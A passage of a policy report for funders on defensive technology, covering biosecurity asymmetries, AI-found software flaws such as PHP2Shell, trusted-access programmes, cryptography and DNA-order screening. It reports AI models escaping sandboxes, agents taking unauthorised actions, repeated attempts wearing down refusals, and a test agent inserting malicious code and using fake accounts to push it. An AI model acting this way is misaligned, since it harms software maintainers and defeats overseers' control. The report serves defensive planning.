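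Rebutting false stories one at a time may be similar. If rebuttals neutralise four stories in five, doubling both the stories and the rebuttals doubles the number of stories that people still believe. A way to verify official messages has better prospects, because official channels are limited in number and a government could cover them all.

### Why attackers have the advantage in biology

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work. In 2025 Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied them in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*. They compare attackers and defenders on five points and conclude that attackers currently have the advantage, according to Stephen Turner's summary, *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025).

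Four of the five points favour attackers. A released pathogen multiplies exponentially, while a vaccine has to go through discovery, testing, approval, manufacture and distribution. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccine doses, stockpiles and response teams cost billions every year. Attackers need only one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or an engineered variant, and they choose the time and place. They can keep trying after failures, whereas one failure by defenders could be catastrophic. The fifth point, access to tools and knowledge, favours defenders, because governments and drug companies have more money, better laboratories and no need to hide. Aveggio and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

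The cost comparison is the weakest of these arguments. It compares the cost of one attack with the cost of preparing for all of them, and it counts the defences that act after release, whereas a company that refuses to sell a dangerous DNA sequence may stop the same attack for the price of a database check. The point about failure also favours attackers less than it seems to, because each failed attempt gives the police another chance to notice.

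Technology could change some of these asymmetries much more than others:

- **The number of possible pathogens** is the most promising. A pathogen-agnostic defence, meaning one that works against many disease agents including unknown ones, takes away most of the benefit of choosing an unusual germ. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, examine physical measures that could do this.
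- **Speed** can improve in two ways. Vaccine makers can work faster, or defenders can install equipment before the attack, so that the response time is zero.
- **Cost** falls if the same equipment also prevents colds and flu, because schools and offices then have their own reason to pay for part of it.
- **Tolerance for failure** is harder to change. Suppliers who report suspicious orders, and don't merely refuse them, would make each failed attempt more dangerous for the attacker.
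- **Access to tools** is moving in the attackers' favour. Here defenders are mostly trying to keep an advantage they already have, for instance by restricting the most hazardous data and software.

How urgent this is depends partly on what attackers can already do, and informed people disagree about that. An RNA biologist claims in the defence policy magazine War on the Rocks (2026) that adversaries can design and use engineered threats within weeks. The biologist, whose laboratory contributed to Moderna's Covid vaccine, also asks Congress to restore funding for mRNA research. A later RAND report's lead author took a calmer view in August 2026, telling the news site Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

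Neither view establishes how likely an attack is, because that also depends on whether people want to carry one out. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the article adds that those who do rarely have the necessary skill in biology.

### Five questions to ask of a technology

Few funders will ever have enough data to calculate F(A, D), but they can still ask what would change it. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) lists six influences on whether an AI system mainly protects or threatens society: its capabilities, who has access to it, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, its safeguards, and the society around it. Combined with the results above, these influences suggest five questions that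 apply to a lamp as well as to an AI system.

One test is who can use the technology. A tool equally available to everyone may still favour one side if only that side has a use for it, as with a smoke alarm, which doesn't help attackers.

**Does it reveal weaknesses?** A tool that reveals weaknesses favours defenders only to the extent that they repair those weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

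**How fast can each side deploy the technology?** Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit recently published flaws in PaperCut, a printing program. The agents were running code on a victim's machine in under four hours, and the campaign eventually reached at least 440 installations in 48 countries. Defenders in critical services have to move more slowly. Bengio and colleagues note that these defenders need assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they adopt it, that there is no standard way to provide that assurance, and that attackers can do without it.

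**Can attackers adapt?** The cheaper it is for them to switch to another target, method or pathogen, the less the defence is worth.

**Does the technology make its owner more aggressive by making them safer?** The essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* gives the example of a country building better bunkers, which might start more wars or provoke an enemy to attack before the bunkers are finished.

The table applies the questions to three technologies. The lamp uses ultraviolet light to inactivate germs in the air of an occupied room, and the section on engineered pandemics covers how well such lamps work. The surveillance system, described earlier, reads everyone's messages for signs of attack planning.

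| Question | Vulnerability finder | Air-cleaning lamp | Surveillance system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it? | Anyone, unless its makers give defenders trusted access first | Anyone, but it gives an attacker almost no help | Whoever controls the network, usually a state |
| Does it reveal weaknesses? | Yes, that is its purpose | No | Yes: who opposes the owner, and whom they talk to |
| How fast can each side deploy it? | Attackers within hours; hospitals only after testing | Slow to install, but works as soon as a pathogen arrives | Slow to build, but the owner can add new targets quickly |
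| Can attackers adapt? | Yes, by using stolen passwords, for example | Partly, by choosing a germ that spreads by another route | Yes, if they are careful enough to avoid monitored channels |
| Does safety make its owner more aggressive? | Possibly, if a state secures its own networks and keeps quiet about flaws in other countries' | Hardly, if the lamps are on sale everywhere | Yes, because a ruler who can spot opposition early has less reason to compromise |

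The lamp does best on this test. Its main weakness is that it takes a long time to install, but more funding can speed that up. Even if it fails to stop an attack, it doesn't shift the balance towards attackers.

The vulnerability finder could help defenders more than attackers, or the reverse, depending on factors its developers and funders can influence. The foundation could require that maintainers get the tool before the public, and set aside much of the grant for repairs. Without these measures, the grant might fund the middle of the curve, where attackers do best.

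For the surveillance system, the answers depend on who owns it, and ownership can change after an election or a coup. The system may catch careless terrorists, but it works best against people who take no precautions, including most ordinary dissidents. *Beyond Defensive Technology* extends the worry to research that looks harmless. Making AI models resistant to manipulation is a standard safety goal, but it would also benefit a dictator who wants monitoring software that nobody can trick.

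Adding the answers into a score would be a mistake, because one bad answer can outweigh four good ones. For example, a surveillance system that stopped every terrorist but made a dictatorship permanent would still be a terrible choice.

### The objection from international relations

A 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct argues that enthusiasts for defensive technology misuse the concept of an offence-defence balance. It criticises what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that innovation alone can make defence dominant and so make the world safe. The essay starts from Garfinkel and Dafoe's point that there are many such balances, then argues that improving one can worsen others.

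Suppose Countryland would have to spend three times as much to invade Nationplace as Nationplace would spend to resist, a balance of 3 to 1. Nationplace, however, could attack Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would spend to resist, a balance of 1 to 6. If the units are comparable, Countryland would spend 6 to defend itself but only 3 to attack, so it may strike first even though Nationplace is well defended. Multiplying the two balances gives 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, and a result below one means that the rivalry as a whole favours attack. A funder who looked only at Nationplace's defences would miss this.

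Countryland then builds an impenetrable wall, which solves its problem with Nationplace. But a third country, Stateground, has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons, which it had never used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The wall removes that fear. The author suggests that Countryland might have done better to ally with Stateground, and argues more generally that people worried about catastrophe put too much effort into technology and too little into the institutions that maintain alliances, investigate threats and neutralise them.

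*When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) treats it as an open question whether a meaningful offence-defence balance affects the likelihood of war. Even theorists who use the concept don't agree that a little more defence is always better. In the mathematical model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because they then need expensive arsenals to keep the peace and fight large wars when it fails. If offence starts with a strong advantage, improving defence only enough to make that advantage moderate could therefore leave both states worse off.

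These arguments concern rival states, but much of the case for defensive technology concerns other dangers. The essay grants that in lone-wolf bioterrorism one side can reasonably be treated as always the defender. A terrorist cell has no cities to invade, and a laboratory accident involves no strategy. An air filter in a school helps protect against both and threatens nobody. The essay also supports "careful defensive steering" as part of a broader package, which is close to what Sandbrink and colleagues proposed. Buterin's programme already rejects some defences because of the power they would give their owners, so not every version of the approach is naive. The essay gives no figures to show that technology gets too large a share of the money or effort.

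The wall story also assumes that a wall can stop a highly contagious disease, and the author concedes that the problem may vanish if people still cross the border. A more realistic example is a state that secretly vaccinates its own population against a pathogen it is preparing to release. This is dangerous because only one side is protected. Air filters with public designs, or a vaccine that other countries can also make, don't create that advantage.

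The reply does not justify the hope that better defences will do much to settle conflicts between great powers or restrain a government that turns its defences on its own citizens. The safety of the surveillance system depends on whether a court or legislature can stop its owner from misusing it, and engineers cannot provide that legal check.

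## Defences against cyberattack

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, was the first it had placed at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal.

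Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also escaped a browser's protective sandbox and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and sells defensive tools, so it isn't a neutral judge. Still, planners can no longer rely on the estimate from Murray and colleagues' simulated experts that AI systems could not yet help much with sophisticated break-ins.

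### The disclosures of October 2026

Lake (2026) reports in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that some security experts call October 2026 "Black October". The name covers several kinds of events, including attacks by people using AI tools, human error, and AI agents that took unauthorised actions. One of the most serious was the disclosure of two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites.

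The two flaws are together known as PHP2Shell. In one, if PHP ran out of memory at a particular moment, it left incomplete data behind and later treated it as valid. The other could let a visitor's request reuse memory from an earlier request. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use either flaw to run code on the server without a password.

A person noticed the first signs of the flaws, and AI later helped to expose them. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer working for the foundation, which pays people to maintain PHP, noticed the out-of-memory problem in 2024. Nobody could find a way to exploit it at the time. A researcher at the security firm Calif found one on 11 August 2026. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault on the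 same day, and on 24 August the cloud security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it.

The first observed attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws came on 17 October, four days before PHP released its fixes, and mass attempts began shortly after the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). On 23 October, *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reported no confirmed break-ins. Three days later, the American cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaws as under active attack. Break-ins followed, but mass attacks did not, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. That might be because the attack is hard to make reliable, or because companies such as Cloudflare had prepared protections before the announcement. Planners should not assume that the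 next flaw of this size will do as little damage.

It is less clear how many servers were patched. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* counts fixed and affected services every hour, but it relies on the version each server reports, and some suppliers add a fix without changing the version number. Many servers will never get an official fix, because PHP no longer issues fixes for version 8.1 or older. Arakas et al. (2026) examined six popular server programs, including PHP, on more than 44 million machines and found that at least 6 million, about one in seven, ran a version that no longer gets security updates.

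Even careful operators had to patch twice. Another serious PHP flaw became public two days after the October release, and *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that its fix was not due until November. On 19 November PHP repaired seven more critical flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one problem was that the original PHP2Shell fix had been incomplete.

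### Where the time goes

A flaw has to pass through six steps before users are safe from it, and PHP2Shell shows how unevenly the time can fall.

| Step | What has to happen | PHP2Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone notices a possible weakness | 2024, during another repair |
| Verification | Someone shows that an attacker could really use it | 11 August 2026 |
| Disclosure | The finder tells the maintainers privately, and they decide who else should know | From 11 August until word leaked on 20 October |
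| Repair | The maintainers choose and write a fix that does not break other software | Stalled from 2024, then took about ten weeks |
| Release | The maintainers publish the fix, which also shows attackers where to look | 21 October |
| Installation | Everyone who runs the software finds the affected machines, tests the fix and applies it | Never, on many old machines |

The repair stalled because PHP's security team disliked all of the several possible fixes. Some would have broken older software, one kind risked making servers easier to crash, and others required changes to many add-ons that outsiders maintain. The team decided by consensus, few of its members understood that part of the code, and it had no working attack to make the matter urgent. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure", and the team has started moving towards majority decisions. A better tool for finding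 flaws would not have settled the disagreement, but a convincing demonstration of an attack in 2024 might have.

Verifying vulnerability reports also takes more time as AI makes them easy to produce. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. By contrast, Tarreau judges that most new reports to the Linux kernel's maintainers are correct. A funder should therefore ask how many of a tool's findings maintainers confirm, and whether each one comes with a demonstration.

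Disclosure involves a trade-off between preparation and secrecy. If each organisation told in advance has a 1% chance of leaking, telling 50 gives a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39% chance of a leak. If nobody is told, hosting companies cannot prepare. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for handling such cases, which lets the maintainers decide who learns first. The first attack attempts came three days before the PHP leak, so some attackers had either learned of the flaws earlier or found them independently.

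Installation is usually the slowest step, and in the flaw model described earlier a fix does not count as a repair until it is installed. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that on the day of the release operators had to work out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. CISA gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October, eight days after the release. Some owners switched off their machines, and Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, counts hundreds of websites that went offline.

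Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI might one day install urgent patches automatically without interrupting a website. That would help most small sites. But one bad automatic update can make many computers fail at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals postponed operations. Automatic patching for essential services needs a staged rollout and a quick way to undo a faulty patch.

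### What machines can find and repair

The best controlled test of automatic repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025 and was run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. The seven finalists built systems to find and fix, without human help, flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs. A system earned points for producing an input that triggered a flaw, and more for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program. Speed and accuracy also affected the score.

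DARPA reported that the finalists together found 54 (86%) of the planted flaws and repaired 43 (68%). In the previous year's semifinal, the figures were 37% and 25%. The average cost was about $152 per task, and the average patch took 45 minutes. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11.

These percentages overstate how well any one system did, because a flaw counted as found if at least one of the seven teams found it. The $152 was the cost of a task, which was a piece of code to analyse, not of a repaired flaw. The contest could check whether a patch worked but not whether the program's maintainers would accept it, which was the step that held up PHP for two years.

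Later systems have gone well beyond the contest. The Hacker News (2026) lists flaws that OpenAI's models found in software that experts had scrutinised for years, including a 23-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, 34 in FreeBSD and ten exploitable ones in Apple's Safari browser. The security firm Trail of Bits, which came second in the DARPA contest, then joined OpenAI in a project that paired the firm's engineers with software maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week they found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects. Many other findings were still private at that point, so the gap between bugs and repairs was probably smaller than it looks.

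SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) reports that by June 2026 OpenAI was describing patching as the new bottleneck. Its own experience supports this. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a sprint in which the company mobilised more than 250 people to find and fix flaws in its own systems. If a leading AI laboratory needs that many staff to act on its own models' findings, a hospital with two technicians will need a great deal of help with patching.

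### Removing whole classes of flaw

Patching removes flaws one at a time, while some defences make a whole class of flaws impossible or harmless. These defences cost more at the start, but they don't require defenders to fix each flaw before attackers exploit it.

Memory-safe languages are the most practical of these defences. In older languages such as C, programmers manage the computer's memory by hand, and a mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data belonging to another part of the program. Languages such as Rust, Java and Go prevent most of these mistakes automatically. Microsoft and Google have each estimated that memory errors caused about 70% of the serious flaws in their large C and C++ programs. Both PHP2Shell flaws were memory errors. PHP programmers rarely have to think about memory, but the program that runs their code is written in C.

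Google wrote new parts of Android, its phone software, in memory-safe languages and mostly left the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google explains the drop by saying that most flaws are in new code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. But AI models are now finding flaws that people missed for decades, so the oldest code that faces the internet may be worth rewriting.

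The main cost is skilled labour, both to learn the new language and to connect new parts to old ones. Safe languages also don't prevent other kinds of error. Log4Shell, one of the worst flaws of 2021, was in a Java library that carried out instructions hidden in the text it was supposed to record. A program like PHP's interpreter would also still need some code that handles memory directly, and Rust lets programmers switch off several of its checks for such code.

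Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a particular property. Suppose a server copies a message into a space that holds 64 bytes, and the sender states that the message is *n* bytes long. The program sets *k* to the smaller of *n* and 64, then copies bytes 0 to *k* − 1. The property to prove is that it never writes past the end of the space. Since *k* is at most 64, the program never writes past position 63, which is the last in the space. This holds for every *n*, whereas a tester could try only some values.

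The program still has a dangerous flaw. If the sender claims 60 bytes but sends only 5, the server also copies 55 bytes of adjacent memory, which might contain somebody's password. The proof covered only writing to memory, not reading from it. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the library that encrypted much of the web's traffic, was an error of this sort. If *k* is the smallest of *n*, 64 and the number of bytes that actually arrived, the programmer can prove that both reading and writing are safe, but only if they think to check reading.

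Formally verifying software has taken a lot of labour. Klein and colleagues (2009) verified seL4, the core of a small operating system, which has 8,700 lines of C code. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, and the proof would need revising whenever the code changed. The seL4 proof also assumed that the hardware and a few other parts worked correctly. AI should greatly reduce the labour, because a small, trusted program can check a proof no matter who or what wrote it. People would still have to choose the right properties to prove. For now, verification makes most sense for small components that many others rely on, such as encryption libraries.

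Isolation limits the damage when a component fails by stopping the failure from spreading. In a DARPA programme in the 2010s, engineers used seL4 to separate the parts of an unmanned helicopter's computer. Professional hackers who started with control of one part could not reach the flight controls. A hospital that separates its appointments portal from its ward systems also uses isolation, but with much weaker guarantees. Isolation fails if an attacker can break through the barrier. Astra escaped from a browser sandbox, and engineers at Trail of Bits found that another AI model could break out of a virtual machine, a common way to confine software.

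### Who gets the strongest models first

The purpose of trusted access is to buy time for all this work by giving vetted defenders a head start.

Anthropic's version, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic chose the members, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Choosing a few large suppliers is efficient, because one fix from Microsoft can protect every customer who installs it, but it also favours organisations that were already among the best defended.

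OpenAI's Daybreak programme serves a wider range of defenders. OpenAI had begun vetting defenders in February 2026 by checking individuals' identities and letting companies apply on behalf of their security teams. Daybreak now has several levels. OpenAI gave Astra's most advanced abilities first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to members of the Daybreak Blue level. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* adds subsidised access, training and technical support for operators of essential services.

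PHP benefited from both companies' tools. The PHP Foundation scanned the language with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026 and later used another Daybreak tool to check whether reported flaws were real. The scan doesn't seem to have settled the out-of-memory problem, since the foundation says reports that began in August made the problem's full impact clear. A single scan by a strong model is therefore poor evidence that software is safe.

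Vetting can establish who people are but not what they will do, and a thief can steal a vetted person's account, so the companies also rely on refusals and monitoring. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and other safeguards monitor for repeated abuse, but refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. Refusals also hinder defenders, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow some legitimate security work at launch.

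Those left out include independent researchers without an institution to vouch for them, volunteers who maintain software libraries, and hospitals that have no one to use the tools. Some countries also have to wait. OpenAI's support for essential services goes to American operators first, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), though OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government in September. This means a private company is deciding which governments count as defenders, the kind of concentrated authority that d/acc warns against.

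The case for trusted access holds as long as the restricted models are well ahead of those attackers can get. But defenders benefit only from the flaws they fix before attackers catch up, so a programme that provides models without helping people install patches may waste most of that lead.

### Replacing weakening cryptography

Encryption protects passwords, payments and software updates. Much of it still uses RSA, which is secure only while nobody can split a very large number into the two primes that produced it, a task that gets harder as the number gets longer.

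The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition reached 862 bits with its AI agent Devin, then Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 with Claude. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines. Weis said that 1024-bit keys were now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of such chips.

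This does not mean RSA is broken, because most current systems use keys of at least 2048 bits. By the standard formula for the best known method, factoring a 1024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, and factoring a 2048-bit number takes about a billion times as much as factoring a 1024-bit one. The immediate task is to find and replace the short keys remaining in old equipment.

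A large quantum computer would break RSA encryption at any practical key length. The American standards agency NIST published the first replacements in 2024. Attackers can copy encrypted records today and decrypt them once such a computer exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca therefore judges urgency by adding the number of years that data must stay secret to the number of years the replacement will take. If the total is greater than the number of years until the computer exists, the replacement is already late. For example, a hospital that must keep patients' records private for 30 years and needs 5 years to change its systems is already late if the computer arrives within 35 years.

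Replacements can fail as well. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Key strength is normally counted in bits, so an attack on a 128-bit key would need 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

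Nobody was using HAWK, so its withdrawal did little harm. The harm would have been much greater if manufacturers had built HAWK into a million medical devices. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, which is little to spend on testing a standard that much of the world may depend on. A funder could pay to test every remaining candidate in the same way. Buyers can protect themselves by insisting on equipment whose cryptography they can replace with a software update and, where possible, by combining an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both.

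### What deserves priority

Hospitals buy most of their software, so a tool that finds new flaws in it gives them little they can act on. They would gain more from backups that no administrator can alter or delete, regular practice at restoring them, and strong protection for administrators' accounts. The next priority is a list of every internet-facing machine, and someone on duty at night with the authority to disconnect any of them. Replacing cryptography matters for privacy but would do little to stop ransomware, because the gangs get in through stolen passwords and unpatched servers.

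Utilities often cannot patch a controller without stopping the equipment it runs. OpenAI recommends other safeguards for such systems, provided the operator checks that they work. For a water company, that means separating the controls from the office network, limiting remote access and keeping staff who can run the pumps by hand. Equipment may stay in place for 20 years, so the contract should require replaceable cryptography and supplier support for that whole period.

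**Small open-source projects** need more people to fix vulnerabilities. PHP's fix stalled even though the project had a foundation, paid staff and the attention of several AI companies, and a library with one volunteer has a worse chance of completing one. A funder could employ a shared team of engineers who move between projects, confirm reports, write and test patches, and help settle disputes over difficult fixes. Maintainers also need time to review contributions and reject bad code. According to Lake, in a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated project and used fake accounts to press for its acceptance, but the maintainers rejected it.

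The foundation's first proposal is therefore worth funding if most of the money goes to repair and installation, because searching for vulnerabilities is becoming the cheap part of the work. At DARPA's average cost, a thousand automated tasks would cost $152,000, roughly what one experienced security engineer might earn in a year.

Success would be better measured by tracking whether repairs reach users than by counting the flaws found. That count rises when search improves, but also when software gets worse.

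| Indicator | Starting point | Sign of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a verified report to a released fix | 71 days for PHP2Shell | Shorter times without more fixes that fail |
| Share of exposed machines with the fix after 7 and 30 days | Varies by flaw; Censys' tracker is a model for measuring it | A higher share in hospitals and utilities as well as large companies |
| Share of machines running software that no longer gets updates | About one in seven across six popular programs | A steady fall, because owners replace or disconnect them |
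| Time a hospital needs to restore its records | Each hospital must measure its own in a drill | Hours, with administrators' accounts assumed stolen |
| Share of sensitive data under quantum-resistant encryption | Each organisation needs an inventory first | Long-lived secrets move first |

A funder can write the first two into a grant, and should ask for them by sector, because companies that patch automatically could produce a good average while a regional hospital is still trying to find out which of its servers run PHP.

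## Defences against engineered pandemics

A vaccine is medicine's closest equivalent to a software patch. Scientists have to identify the threat, design a fix, test it and get it to everyone who needs it. PHP's maintainers took 71 days to fix PHP2Shell, whereas the first Covid vaccines took about eleven months, and health services then had to vaccinate people individually. An engineered disease could do most of its damage before a vaccine reaches the people who need it.

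Pathogen-agnostic defences can be put in place before anyone knows what the next pathogen will be. An air filter traps small particles whatever germ they carry, so a school can install one years in advance. It also keeps working when the germ mutates, while a drug made for one pathogen may stop working. By early 2023, new variants had made every antibody drug aimed at the Covid virus so unreliable that American regulators no longer authorised any.

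Vaccines protect people wherever they go, including at home and on the bus, and keep working for months without further effort. A filter protects only the room it is in, a respirator works only while someone wears it, and neither does much against a disease that spreads through food or insect bites. Planners therefore need pathogen-agnostic measures to hold the disease back from the first day and a vaccine to take over later. They should also start early because, as Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue in *Biosecurity Strategy*, better AI may quickly speed up attackers' work, but nobody can install physical equipment at that pace.

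### Checking DNA orders

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA online for work such as developing vaccines. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) describes two checks a supplier can run before shipping an order. Software compares the sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. The supplier also looks at the customer's employer, publications and any sanctions to judge whether the order has a legitimate purpose. Vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses, so a match is only a reason to look more closely at the customer. The American government guidance explained in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* extends the customer check to everyone who will receive the DNA and recommends that all parties keep records.

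IFP and its research partners compared more than 200 points at which defenders could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as DNA synthesis. Nearly every route to an engineered pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and an order for it shows much more about who the customer is and what they want than an order for pipettes does.

Checking sequences is cheap, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three free tools for it. In 2025, researchers found and repaired gaps in screening software. Checking customers costs more because people still do most of the work. In one study cited by IFP, AI assistance cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18 and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer.

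How much of the market screens orders is less clear. According to AEI, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who promise to screen, represent most of the world's gene synthesis capacity. But a few large companies can account for most of that capacity, so it is a poor guide to how many suppliers screen. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA and judges that voluntary screening has not reached enough of them.

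It recommends that more than 80% of suppliers screen by 2030. In its model, raising the share from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, because a determined buyer can easily find a supplier that doesn't screen. The benefit rises quickly after 50–60%. China has 33% of the suppliers, the United States 25% and the European Union 11%, so even perfect laws in all three would reach only 69%. Meeting the target would also require laws in other countries or voluntary screening.

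IFP supports partial coverage with the example of LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. The comparison makes partial coverage look a little too effective, because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually pick the wrong one, whereas a terrorist may need only one successful order. If 80% of suppliers screen and they catch 90% of dangerous orders, a dangerous order placed at random has a 72% chance of being flagged. Reporting flagged orders to the police is essential because it may end the plot, whereas merely refusing an order lets the buyer try again.

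On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that these suppliers must use screening software verified by the standards agency NIST, check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

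The rules do not cover private companies or individuals who take no federal money. Bills in both houses of Congress could extend them to every supplier, as *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* urged in June. Universal coverage would also resolve a conflict over disclosure. Federally funded researchers need to know which suppliers have certificates, but IFP warns that public lists weaken deterrence by showing who doesn't screen.

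The new US rules on synthetic DNA also face more practical problems. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays biosecurity researchers' reactions reported in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work in time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules apply to new benchtop DNA synthesisers and only encourage manufacturers to buy back old ones. A foundation could pay for buybacks without waiting for Congress.

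Abroad, the European Union's Biotech Act includes screening, Britain made mandatory screening a priority in 2025, and New Zealand has introduced a bill. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules may also spread through trade. IFP found a German supplier that had bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. IFP also cites an estimate that mandatory screening in Britain would return £3.50 for every £1 spent. Any such estimate depends heavily on the assumed probability of an attack, for which nobody has a good figure.

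### Finding a germ nobody is looking for

An ordinary laboratory test looks for one germ or a short list of them. Untargeted sequencing, also called metagenomic sequencing, reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Software then separates the fragments that match known organisms from those that don't.

Scientists first identified the Covid virus by sequencing patient samples. Wu and colleagues (2020) sequenced lung fluid from a man admitted to hospital in Wuhan on 26 December 2019, and released the virus's genome on 11 January. This was fast, but dozens of people were already in hospital. Routine surveillance aims to start earlier, by sequencing samples before any doctor suspects something new.

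One wastewater sample covers a whole town, including people who never see a doctor. But nearly all the genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria and other harmless sources, which makes viruses hard to detect. Whether sequencing picks up a virus depends on how many people have it, how much each of them sheds, how much the sewage dilutes it, how the laboratory prepares the sample and how many genetic fragments it reads.

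*Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm et al., 2025) estimated the share of genetic fragments in wastewater that would come from the Covid virus if 1% of a population caught it in a week. Across the studies analysed, this share ranged from about 4 in 10 billion to about 2 in 10 million, a more than 600-fold difference. If analysts needed 100 viral fragments to be confident, they would have to read about 420 million fragments at the high end of that range and about 260 billion at the low end. At an illustrative price of $1 per million fragments read, one sample would cost about $420 or $260,000.

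Even the cheap version would detect the virus late, once 1% of people were newly infected in a week. In a city of a million, that is 10,000 new infections. Finding the virus at a tenth of that level takes ten times as much sequencing. Laboratories can save money by using molecular probes that pull chosen viruses out of the sample. In two of the studies, this cut the yearly cost of finding a Covid-like virus by a factor of 24 to 29. But the probes target virus families chosen in advance, so the method is less able to find unexpected viruses.

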